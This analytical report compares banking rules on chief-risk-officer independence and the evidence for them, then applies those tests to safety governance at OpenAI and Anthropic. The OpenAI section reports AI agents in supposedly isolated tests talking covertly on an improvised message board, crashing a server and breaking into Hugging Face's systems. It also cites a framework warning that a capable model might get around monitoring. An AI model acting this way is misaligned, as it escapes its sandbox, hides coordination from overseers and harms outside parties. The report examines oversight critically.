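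The Federal Reserve did not join that rule, so its power to enforce Regulation YY against holding companies does not depend on it. The OCC's power to fine may be less certain than it looks. Its head, Jonathan Gould, asked Congress on 1 December 2026 to clarify the agency's authority to seek civil penalties in federal district court, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Touts $64 Billion in Freed Capital, GENIUS Act Rule* (2026).

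In the EU, supervisors can order a bank to strengthen its governance, and the directive provides for fines of up to 10% of annual turnover for serious governance failures. The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. When one of these banks breaks a national law based on a directive, the ECB generally has to ask the national authority to open penalty proceedings, but it can still order the bank to correct the problem.

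UK regulators can restrict a bank's business, fine it, or act against individuals. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, a total of £642,430 after he tried to identify the author of an anonymous letter that criticised a senior employee. The letter is not known to have come from a chief risk officer, but the case shows that regulators can fine a chief executive personally for how he treats internal criticism.

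The table applies the six tests of independence to each set of rules. "No rule" means that the text has no specific requirement, though a bank may still follow the practice voluntarily or because its supervisor presses for it.

| Test | Federal Reserve, Regulation YY | OCC, Appendix D | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct line to the board | Yes, to the risk committee, with a second line to the chief executive | Yes, unrestricted access | Yes | Yes |
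| Private meetings with directors | No rule | No rule, though access is unrestricted | Officer can report independently of senior management | Direct access to the board, but no set private meetings |
| No other executive job | No rule | No front line executive may oversee risk | Yes, with an exception for smaller banks | Yes, with an exception for smaller banks |
| Board controls appointment and removal | No rule | Board or risk committee approves both | Board's overseers approve removal | Board approves removal; regulators approve the new officer |
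| Disclosure of removal | No rule | No rule | Significant banks should tell the supervisor the main reasons | Bank tells the regulators; public register shows the departure without reasons |
| Pay and budget outside the business lines | Pay must support objective assessment; no rule on who sets it | Board or risk committee approves pay; no rule on who sets the budget | Remuneration committee oversees pay; function must have sufficient resources | Remuneration committee oversees pay; function must have sufficient resources |
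| Supervisor's powers after a breach | Private criticism, orders, fines, removal of individuals | Demand for a plan, then an order; fines | Orders to strengthen governance; fines of up to 10% of turnover | Limits on business; fines for the bank; fines or bans for individuals |

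## Does an independent chief risk officer make a bank safer?

A strong risk function seems to help a bank that wants one. US banks with stronger risk functions fared better in the 2007–08 crisis than their rivals. But banks that appointed a chief risk officer or set up a risk committee because the law required it became no safer by the usual measures. In one study, banks that appointed chief risk officers later held more of the riskier kinds of derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a loan or an interest rate).

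Researchers have mostly measured whether a bank has a chief risk officer and how senior the officer is, because banks publish this in their annual filings. They have rarely measured independence itself.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

Banks choose their risk officers, so a bank with a strong one probably differs from other banks in other ways too. Suppose that in a crisis a cautious bank loses 2% of its assets and a bold bank loses 6%, and that risk officers make no difference at all. There are 50 banks of each kind. Cautious boards like strong officers, so 40 of the cautious banks have one and only 10 of the bold banks do. The average loss among the banks with strong officers is

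$$\frac{40 \times 2\% + 10 \times 6\%}{50} = 2.8\%,$$

while the other banks lose 5.2% on average. Anyone who compared these two figures would conclude that strong officers nearly halve a bank's losses, although in this example they do nothing.

The error can also make a strong officer look harmful. A bank that plans to expand its trading may hire one because it expects to need one. If the officer cuts the bank's loss from 6% to 4%, but a cautious bank with no such officer loses 2%, comparing the two banks would wrongly suggest that the officer increased losses.

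Individual cases are also hard to interpret. Silicon Valley Bank went without a chief risk officer for much of 2022 and collapsed in March 2023. The vacancy may have contributed to the collapse, or poor management may have caused both the vacancy and the collapse.

A law that requires every large bank to have a chief risk officer helps researchers measure the officer's effect, because banks can't choose whether to appoint one. But the law changes only the banks that had not already appointed one, which are those that least wanted to. Some of them may give the officer the title but no power. A study of such a law therefore measures the effect on reluctant banks, and an officer whom the board wants and listens to could have a much larger effect.

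### Stronger risk functions in the crisis

The main evidence in favour of strong risk officers comes from Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. They scored the risk functions of 72 listed US bank holding companies for each year from 1994 to 2009. These companies held 78% of the country's banking assets at the end of 2007. Four of the six items in the score concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive officer, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board committee overseeing risk met more often than average and whether any of its independent directors had worked in finance (in about 69% of cases, none had).

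Their main measure of danger is "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about a dozen days). Tail risk was 4.7% across the whole sample. Banks with a higher score in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008. A rise of one standard deviation in the score, roughly the gap between an ordinary bank and a fairly good one, went with tail risk about 11% lower. Ellul and Yerramilli advise caution about the size of these crisis estimates because they come from comparing different banks.

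They then compared each bank with itself in different years from 1995 to 2010. A lasting culture of caution can't explain differences found this way, because it would be the same in every year. A one standard deviation rise in the score was still associated with about 13% lower tail risk, equivalent to an average fall of 4.1% on the worst days instead of 4.7%. This improvement is useful, but it wouldn't save a bank with ruinous losses on its loans.

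The comparison can't separate the chief risk officer's effect from a change in the bank's appetite for risk. For example, a new chief executive might cut back on risky lending and promote the chief risk officer in the same year. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli used the fact that many banks strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000, after a financial crisis in Russia. They predicted each bank's later score from the average improvement at other banks of similar size, which the bank did not control. Banks with higher predicted scores also had lower tail risk.

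This only works if the reforms at similar-sized banks affected a bank's later risk solely through its own risk function. Ellul and Yerramilli sorted the banks into ten size groups, so the test in effect compares larger banks with smaller ones, which may have differed in other ways despite the controls for size. Ellul and Yerramilli accept that a causal effect is very hard to separate from shared preferences, and conclude only that changing preferences can't be the whole explanation.

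One of their own results shows why the selection problem is serious. Banks with high tail risk in 1998 did not strengthen their risk functions more than other banks afterwards, and those functions were still weaker in the following decade. These banks seem to have had a fixed risk appetite that shaped both their lending and their choice of risk officer.

It is also unclear which part of the score matters. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board committee, the lower tail risk and fewer bad loans in the crisis seemed to come mainly from the committee. When they compared each bank with itself over a long period, neither had a statistically significant effect alone. The study therefore supports combining a senior officer with an active, experienced committee. It offers no evidence on reporting lines, which are not part of the score.

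### Who the officer reports to

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) looked at reporting lines. It used governance data from 2006 for 372 US banks and compared shareholders' returns from July 2007 to December 2008. Only 85 banks, mostly larger ones, published enough to show whom the chief risk officer reported to.

Among those 85, the average return was a loss of 26%. In the main estimate, banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did 24 percentage points better than banks with neither reporting line, and banks whose officer reported to the chief executive did 28 points worse, a gap of 52 points between the two. The same pattern appeared in return on equity, which measures profit against shareholders' capital, and held when the researchers changed the dates and the other variables.

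But only seven of the 85 banks had an officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. The main estimate uses sixteen variables to explain the banks' results, so two or three unusual banks could account for much of the gap.

Because the governance data came from before the crisis, poor results in the crisis can't have caused the reporting lines. But selection could still explain the link between them. A board that insists on hearing from the chief risk officer may also ask harder questions about property lending, and those questions, rather than the reporting line, may have protected the bank. Aebi and colleagues say they had no valid statistical instrument to deal with this. They also give no separate estimate for officers with both reporting lines, the arrangement Regulation YY now requires.

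Having a chief risk officer on the bank's executive board made no significant difference to returns. Having a risk committee was associated with returns 31 points lower, but each meeting the committee held in a year was associated with returns about 5 points higher. Taken literally, a committee had to meet at least seven times a year for its bank to do better than a bank with no committee. About twenty banks had a committee, so the exact number means little, but the result suggests that the quarterly meetings in Regulation YY are a low minimum.

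Banks with a larger share of independent directors did no better in the crisis, and in some estimates they did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed managers to maximise shareholders' wealth, which before 2007 meant taking more risk. A director can be independent of the chief executive and still want the bank to lend more, because shareholders, not depositors, elect the board.

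Shareholders' returns are also an imperfect measure of safety. A bank can be a terrible investment and still repay every depositor, and in good times the safest bank may well earn less than its rivals. Aebi and colleagues accept that a stronger risk officer may cost a bank some profit outside a crisis.

### What happened when the law required it

The Dodd-Frank Act and the rules that followed it gave researchers a way around some of these problems. Listed US bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets had to have a risk committee by 2015, and those with at least $50 billion also had to have a chief risk officer. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, compared the banks that had to change with large banks that already complied in 2010. If $R$ is a bank's risk, they estimated

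$$\text{effect} = (R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}})_{\text{had to change}} - (R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}})_{\text{already complied}}.$$

Subtracting the second bracket removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the end of the crisis or the new stress tests. The main measure of risk was the volatility of daily share returns, and the data covered 94 banks from 2005 to 2015.

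Risk fell after 2010 at the banks that had to make changes, but it fell at least as much at the banks that already complied. New risk committees had no significant effect. At the banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer, daily volatility was 0.4 percentage points higher than expected from the comparison, a large difference relative to the typical 1.7%.

These results don't establish that the officers made the banks more dangerous. Only four banks had to appoint one. Risk had also risen more sharply during the crisis at the banks that already complied, so it had more room to fall afterwards, and this alone would make the four look worse. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer significant.

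They also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it, reasoning that a bank with $11 billion in assets is much like a bank with $9 billion except for what the law requires. Again they found no effect from risk committees. They couldn't do the same for chief risk officers, because only three usable banks were close enough to the $50 billion threshold.

The published version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), reached the same conclusion. The researchers summarised it in *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They ran 120 versions of the analysis on data up to 2018, using five measures of risk. Having the committee or officer was associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of them, about what chance would produce, and with significantly higher risk in 14%. The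 other 83% showed no significant effect. Because the versions reuse the same few banks, they are much weaker evidence than 120 separate studies would be.

The more serious limit is that the researchers could not observe independence. In the 2019 paper, they counted a bank as having a chief risk officer if an executive had "risk" in their title. They could not tell from public filings whether that person reported to the chief executive and the risk committee, as the rules required. Their result therefore shows only the effect of having the post, and real independence could still have a large benefit. They also dropped banks that failed or were taken over, although preventing failure is the main reason to have a risk officer.

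Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that the mandate may have had no effect because banks created posts without power, or because closer attention to risk led some banks to take less risk and others to take more. LeBow College of Business' *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023), a summary from the university of one of the researchers, adds that the banks with the most to gain may have had these arrangements before the law.

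*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) supports that last explanation. Banks that set up a risk committee only because of the Dodd-Frank Act did not become less risky. Banks that had chosen to set one up before the law had lower risk, especially when the committee's members had more expertise in risk. The detailed results are more mixed, with voluntary committees associated with lower tail risk but somewhat higher everyday volatility. Because these banks chose to have committees, cautious boards may again explain part of the difference.

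The same researchers interviewed the chairs of 14 bank risk committees, who said their committees actively monitored and didn't just approve whatever managers proposed. The chairs also complained that tasks required by regulators took up much of the time they needed for monitoring. Chairs have a reason to describe their own committees as active, but their complaint about time is more convincing. It suggests that adding to a committee's legal duties can weaken its oversight.

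A mandate may fall short partly because it doesn't supply expertise. Hau and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, recall their earlier finding that German banks with more competent supervisory boards lost less in the financial crisis. Aebi and colleagues, however, found that US banks with more former bankers and insurers on the board did no better, and sometimes did worse. A career in banking may teach directors how loans go wrong, but it may also make them favor the business that makes those loans.

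The studies published since 2024 strengthen the case that legally requiring a committee or an officer is not enough. They don't settle whether independence helps, because they don't compare independent officers with those who aren't.

### How a risk officer can increase risk

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) followed 157 of the largest US banks from 1995 to 2010, when many appointed their first chief risk officer. It found that banks with these officers expanded their use of new and complex derivatives.

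One of the two mechanisms they propose is the officers' training. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put pressure on companies to control risk, and many banks responded by appointing chief risk officers. *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), UC Irvine's notice of a talk by Dobbin, explains that these officers had learned to maximise risk-adjusted returns, meaning the profit a bank earns for the risk it takes. Officers with this aim try to use all the risk the bank allows itself as profitably as they can, rather than minimise risk.

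Suppose a board will accept a loss of up to $100 million in a severe downturn, and the bank's models put the likely loss at $60 million. A cautious risk officer sees the remaining $40 million as a margin for error, while one who wants to maximise risk-adjusted returns sees it as unused capacity and may recommend derivatives that bring the bank up to its limit. If losses are a quarter higher than the models predicted, the cautious officer's bank loses $75 million and stays within the limit. The other bank loses $125 million, even though its risk officer kept the predicted loss within the limit.

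Pernell told the American Sociological Association that chief risk officers came to see staying below the risk limit as a disservice to shareholders. Making these officers more independent would not solve the problem, because they sincerely believe in using the full limit. A board that wants higher returns might even welcome that view.

The other mechanism is moral licensing, a psychological term for people's tendency to feel freer to behave badly after doing something good. Pernell and colleagues argue that something similar happens in organisations. Once a bank has appointed someone to look after risk in the second line of defence, the managers of its trading desks, who are in the first line, police their own risks less. A banker who used to check how many flats in a new building had buyers may now leave that to the risk team, which sees only the papers the banker sends it.

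Both mechanisms are plausible, but selection could produce the same pattern. A bank that intends to trade more derivatives has good reason to appoint a chief risk officer first. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading businesses did have stronger risk functions, but still found lower tail risk at banks with strong functions. Derivatives can also reduce risk, such as when a bank uses them to hedge against rising interest rates. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no significant increase in derivatives at the banks that had to appoint an officer, but with four such banks they could easily have missed an increase.

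### The evidence for each of the six tests

A direct line to the board has the most support, though that support comes largely from the thirteen banks in Aebi and colleagues' study whose chief risk officers reported to the board or to the chief executive. This evidence is a reasonable basis for preferring the board line, particularly since it takes little to set up, but not for expecting a difference in returns close to 52 points.

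None of these studies measured private meetings between the officer and the directors. The closest evidence is that banks whose risk committees met often did better in the crisis, but this doesn't show who attended those meetings. The committee chairs whom Stulz and colleagues interviewed did stress the value of direct access to senior risk staff.

We can't learn much about dual hatting from the research either, because it often counts officers with two jobs as chief risk officers. Aebi and colleagues included a "Chief Strategy and Risk Officer" and an "Executive VP – Finance & Risk". According to Balasubramanyan and colleagues, Ellul and Yerramilli counted a chief lending officer whose duties covered the whole bank. If dual hatting is as harmful as the Basel Committee fears, counting these people with full-time risk officers would make the post look less useful than it is.

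Researchers have studied how much risk officers earn, while the banking rules mainly cover who sets their pay and what it depends on. Ellul and Yerramilli treat high pay as a sign of influence, and cite a 2009 study by Keys and colleagues in which lenders with relatively well-paid risk managers had fewer mortgage defaults. But high pay could also come from bonuses tied to the bank's profits, a practice the rules are meant to discourage. None of the studies in this group measured the risk function's budget.

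Few studies have examined board control of the chief risk officer's appointment and removal, although it is probably the protection that matters most to an officer deciding whether to object. The OCC may soon exempt most banks from its heightened standards, which would let researchers compare the banks that no longer need the board's approval to remove their head of risk with the few that still do. Some exempt banks would surely keep requiring that approval voluntarily, which would make the comparison less informative.

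Disclosure of removal is the least studied of the six. To test whether it protects officers, a researcher would need to know which departures were dismissals and why the bank wanted the officer gone. Where banks don't have to disclose this, a forced resignation looks the same in the records as a retirement.

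## To whom does OpenAI's head of safety report?

OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, reports to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Glaese probably reports to the chief research officer and he to the chief executive, which would put three executives between Jain and the board. OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, which is more power than the Basel Committee asks banks to give a risk committee. But OpenAI doesn't appear to have given any safety executive a published right to go directly to the Safety and Security Committee.

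### The July 2026 reorganisation

Johannes Heidecke became OpenAI's head of safety systems in 2024. His work covered alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend) and tests for dangerous capabilities. In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under a single leader and Heidecke left, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Glaese, whose role was new. Jain became interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent replacement.

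Jain still seems to hold the post. In August an OpenAI spokesperson called her "our head of safety" in a statement to Constantin, without the word "interim". She may have the job permanently, or the spokesperson may have shortened her title.

The line from the people who assess severe risks to the board seems to be:

1. The research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement report to Jain.
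2. Jain reports to Glaese.
3. Glaese probably reports to Chen, who runs research and announced her new role.
4. Chen probably reports to the chief executive, Sam Altman, as chief research officers usually do.
5. Altman answers to the company's board.

A warning from Jain therefore takes four steps to reach the directors, compared with one in a bank that follows the Basel principles. Jain is probably three levels below the chief executive, while a head of risk under the OCC's heightened standards is one level below.

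Each extra step is another chance for someone to soften a warning or hold it back. Suppose that each of the three executives above Jain passes on 90% of the serious warnings they receive. Then only

$$0.9^3 \approx 73\%$$

of her warnings reach the board, even though no single executive suppresses many. The real figure could be much higher or lower, since executives who share a launch date may all hold back the same warning.

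Chen explained the arrangement in a statement, saying that safety work should be "integrated with frontier-model development" and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Critics reply that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product. The arrangement Chen describes would give safety staff influence over decisions while researchers are still building the model. OpenAI could also give safety staff a direct line to the board, so that they are heard when the people building the model disagree with them.

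### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain the risk. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams reportedly took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

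OpenAI denied this on 18 August. The spokesperson told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said the leaders for each type of risk report to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

The two sides agree that separate senior people handle separate risks, but disagree about whether those people still form a team. This may be partly an argument over the word "team", but it matters whether anyone puts the findings together, because some risks depend on a combination of abilities. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework warns that a model good at both hacking and long independent tasks might get around the company's monitoring. OpenAI could then lose track of every other risk. A cyber specialist and an autonomy specialist, each looking at one set of results, could miss this.

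Constantin's original article said that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI's answer implies that Jain has it. That is reasonable if she has the time and staff to combine the results, but she also runs the rest of safety systems.

OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro as head of preparedness early in 2026, but his current role is unclear. Engadget reported in July that the company still had someone in that post, but the spokesperson's August statement, as Constantin quotes it, mentions only Jain and the research leaders. Scandinaro may be one of those leaders, or he may have moved to other work or left the company.

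Sources also disagree about when the team ended. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page, says it ended just before OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July. The Financial Times says it ended some weeks after the break-in. If the newspaper is right, the change can't have contributed to the break-in, though it could affect how well OpenAI prevents future ones.

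### Who decides whether to release a model

The decision to release a model follows a different path from the reporting line. Under the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025 and apparently still in force, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend release, more testing or stronger protections, but the company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, decides. The Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and require information from the leadership, and the board can reverse it.

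The Safety Advisory Group has some authority of its own. It approves the threat models, which determine what staff test for.

The DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* reports that when OpenAI introduced the first version of the framework in December 2023, the chief executive appointed the group's members for one-year terms. If he still appoints them, he chooses the people whose advice he may reject, and can replace them within a year if he finds them too cautious.

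The Preparedness Framework describes the group's members as "OpenAI leaders" from across the company, but OpenAI called them "internal safety leaders" when it announced the framework. If the first description is more accurate, the group may include executives who want the product to launch. A bank would have the same problem if its head of lending sat on the body that reviews loans.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) take a harsher view of the framework than OpenAI does. OpenAI can point to some firm rules, such as the requirement that a model reaching the "High" threshold have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release. But the chief executive decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, unless the committee or the board intervenes.

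Much can depend on such judgements, because the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development if a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In August OpenAI found that its model Astra was close to this threshold for cyberattacks and began rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach the threshold.

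Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocates that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, objects that the company had still not updated the framework. It describes the safeguards for Astra as improvised and notes that OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and planned to release Astra soon. The rule's wording allows OpenAI to answer that it had to specify safeguards, which it did, but did not have to publish a new framework first. But the rule is much weaker than it looks if OpenAI can satisfy it by writing the standard after it has built the model. At the end of September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for the written safety arguments it thinks a training run should require.

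OpenAI wrote a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, to comply with Californian and European law. In it, OpenAI promises to write down why a model's risks are acceptable, "as informed by recommendations" from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts. Not For Private Gain points out that the Preparedness Framework assigns the group the job of deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold or has sufficient safeguards, but the newer framework doesn't. OpenAI risks penalties under California's law if it breaks the newer framework, so the group has its larger role in the document that OpenAI could more easily change or ignore.

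The head of safety systems has one formal power under the newer document. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the head is among the executives who can propose changes to it, along with the general counsel and the chief information security officer. This power is useful, but it doesn't help an officer who thinks colleagues are breaking the existing rules.

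### The Safety and Security Committee

The safety committee that OpenAI formed in May 2024 would have failed the Basel Committee's test for a risk committee's chair, because Bret Taylor chaired both it and the board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was also a member, so a safety executive with a complaint about him would have had to take it to a committee that included him. In September 2024 OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight body, and Altman left it. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

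The committee's current powers come largely from a deal with two state attorneys general. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it wanted to reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, and California's supervises charities that operate there. Either could have challenged the plan, but in October 2025 both agreed not to object in return for commitments about how OpenAI would govern itself.

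The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. It keeps this control for as long as it holds a special class of shares. The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, not the company's. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025):

- the committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it;
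- a contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security;
- the committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees;
- on safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests;
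- OpenAI must tell the attorney general before it makes material changes to the committee's authority.

The power to halt a release goes well beyond anything in the Basel principles. The rule about shareholders is also unusual. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to cite shareholders' interests as a reason for releasing a model, whereas a bank's independent directors can still favour risk for that reason. It would be hard to prove, however, that money had influenced OpenAI's directors.

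These commitments are also more binding than OpenAI's own frameworks. The California agreement can end only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute. The attorney general can meet senior managers every quarter and members of one of the nonprofit's committees twice a year. Bank supervisors hold similar meetings, but they also have examiners who can read the bank's files.

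The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out very similar terms. It also required the nonprofit to have, within a year, at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board, one of them Kolter. OpenAI met this condition in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano.

Christiano also joined the Safety and Security Committee. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and worked on evaluating models for the US government. He observes meetings of the company's board but can't vote. He has agreed to stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his government job.

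Christiano is one of the few people with both the expertise to question OpenAI's researchers and some distance from them. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. A director with those beliefs is unlikely to approve a release just because management wants it.

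The rest of the structure is less independent. *OpenAI Report Card* counts 11 members on the nonprofit's board, and all but Kolter and Christiano also sit on the company's board. When Kolter joined the committee in 2024, its other members were Taylor, Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. If the last three are still members, most of the committee also has duties to the company whose releases it may have to stop.

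The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said that its requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions, and that management had not resisted. Not For Private Gain finds this encouraging but notes that the dates and reasons for the delays aren't public. OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September, as reported in Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). A delay alone doesn't show whether the committee ordered it or management chose it.

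The scope of the approval right is uncertain because OpenAI has not published the contract. The right clearly covers some release decisions, but it is less clear whether moving the safety teams under the head of research counts as an action "relating to safety and security". If it does, the committee could have refused the July reorganisation. The reports by The Next Web and Engadget don't mention the committee.

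### How the committee finds out about a problem

The committee can stop a model only if it knows something is wrong with it. Under the California agreement, the committee's chair, Kolter, receives the information that the company regularly gives its own directors, and anything else it gives them about safety and security. This prevents the company from telling its board about a danger without also telling Kolter, but it doesn't help if management tells neither of them.

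The committee can also require reports from the leadership under the Preparedness Framework, and Kolter's testimony shows that it does request more data. These requests work best when the directors already suspect a problem. In a bank, the chief risk officer has to report breached limits whether or not a director asks.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows why this matters. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. In May 2026 OpenAI staff noticed that AI agents in separate, supposedly isolated test environments were communicating on an improvised message board, but the staff did not understand its significance. On 27 June staff investigating suspicious activity traced it to a test of the models' hacking abilities, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed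 testing three days later. The agents later broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier failures. A direct reporting line would probably not have helped in May, because staff hadn't yet recognised the danger. But when they made the decisions of 27 June and 7 July, staff knew that something was wrong and had to choose between safety and keeping the tests running. An officer with a duty to report such choices to the directors might have led OpenAI to stop earlier. After the harm had happened, OpenAI said that the committee would oversee its investigation.

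The committee also seems to have few people to help it look for problems. Not For Private Gain notes that the committee's members are part-time and that there is no public evidence that it has any staff. At the same trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, indicated that the nonprofit had no staff dedicated to AI safety research. He said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If so, the committee has to rely on the company's staff to tell it how safe the company is.

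OpenAI could fix this without changing the agreement. The company must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the resources it reasonably needs, including access to company employees. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could therefore ask the board for several full-time analysts, or for a monthly report directly from Jain, and the company would find it hard to refuse.

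Safety staff below the executive level also seem to have sometimes had informal access to OpenAI's directors. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety and alignment employees, wrote to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group the week after OpenAI dismissed them in autumn 2026. Their *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* says that Balesni had talked to board members and top executives about his work on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring, though this is their own account. It also says that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Informal access is most likely to fail when employees fear for their jobs, because they can't point to a rule that entitles them to contact a director.

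Outside assessors may eventually give the committee another source of information. In November OpenAI began placing staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce inside the company to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors would be much more useful to the committee if they could bring it findings that management disputes.

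### A direct line, private meetings and a second job

OpenAI falls short of the banking standard on the first test of independence, a direct line to the board or its risk committee. As far as is known, Jain reports through Glaese, and the Safety Advisory Group sends its advice to the leadership. The attorneys general's terms give Kolter access to information but don't give any safety executive the right to approach him. The only executive to whom the terms assign a task is the chief compliance officer, who helps train directors in their duties.

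Kolter described the committee as carrying out a final review, so it should hear about every important model. That makes the gap less serious for releases, but the failures before the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, when no release was awaiting review.

The second test, private meetings between the officer and directors, is harder to judge because OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any arrangement for them. The committee is in a good position to hold them, since Altman is no longer a member and the nonprofit is entitled to reasonable access to employees. Kolter could invite Jain to meet the committee regularly without Glaese, Chen or Altman present, and may already do so.

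Whether OpenAI passes the dual-hatting test depends on whom we count as its head of safety. Jain leads the assessment of severe risks, and OpenAI has announced no other executive post for her. Her job spans the first and second lines of defence, but that doesn't obviously break the rule.

Glaese's job involves a conflict of interest, at least by the standards of a bank. She is responsible for both research and safety, so she may have to decide whether one of her teams should delay another's work. Her title resembles "vice president of lending and risk", which the Basel Committee would not accept. If Chen is her superior, he has a stronger conflict, because his main job is to develop more capable models. The OCC's ban on front line executives overseeing risk managers would probably rule out both of them.

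## Who holds the role at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI?

Anthropic has one officer for severe risks, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves releases jointly with the chief executive. Google DeepMind divides this work among several councils, which its safety framework does not name. In frameworks published in 2025, Meta gave the work to a leadership team and xAI gave it to several "risk owners". Anthropic's post most resembles a bank's chief risk officer, but a bank supervisor would probably object that the co-founder who took it in 2024 was also the company's chief science officer.

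Direct access to the board also matters less at most of these companies than at a typical bank. Founders control most of the votes at Meta, at Google DeepMind's parent Alphabet, and probably at SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026. Anthropic's founders will have a majority of the ordinary votes once it goes public, though a separate trust elects most of its directors.

### What the Responsible Scaling Officer does

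On 2 December Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since July, as the current one. It makes a "designated member of staff" responsible for carrying out the policy. The officer:

- proposes changes to the policy;
- approves decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments;
- reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy;
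- oversees how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources;
- receives and deals with reports that someone may have broken the policy;
- decides how to interpret the policy where its meaning is unclear.

This is more authority than the Basel Committee asks banks to give a chief risk officer. Suppose a drug company will pay well to use a model with the biology filters switched off. A chief risk officer could challenge the deal and report it to the board. The Responsible Scaling Officer reviews the contract and must also approve any new deployment decision the deal requires.

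The drawback is that the same person helps write the rules, interprets them, approves releases under them and hears complaints about those releases. Unlike a chief risk officer who can only veto loans, Anthropic's officer has a reason to defend past approvals. An employee who thinks a release broke the policy may be complaining to the person who approved it.

Anthropic doesn't specify in the policy who appoints or can remove the officer, or who judges the officer's work. The post may be senior. Staff who want to report a breach must be able to go to at least one executive "who does not report to" the officer, which suggests that some executives might.

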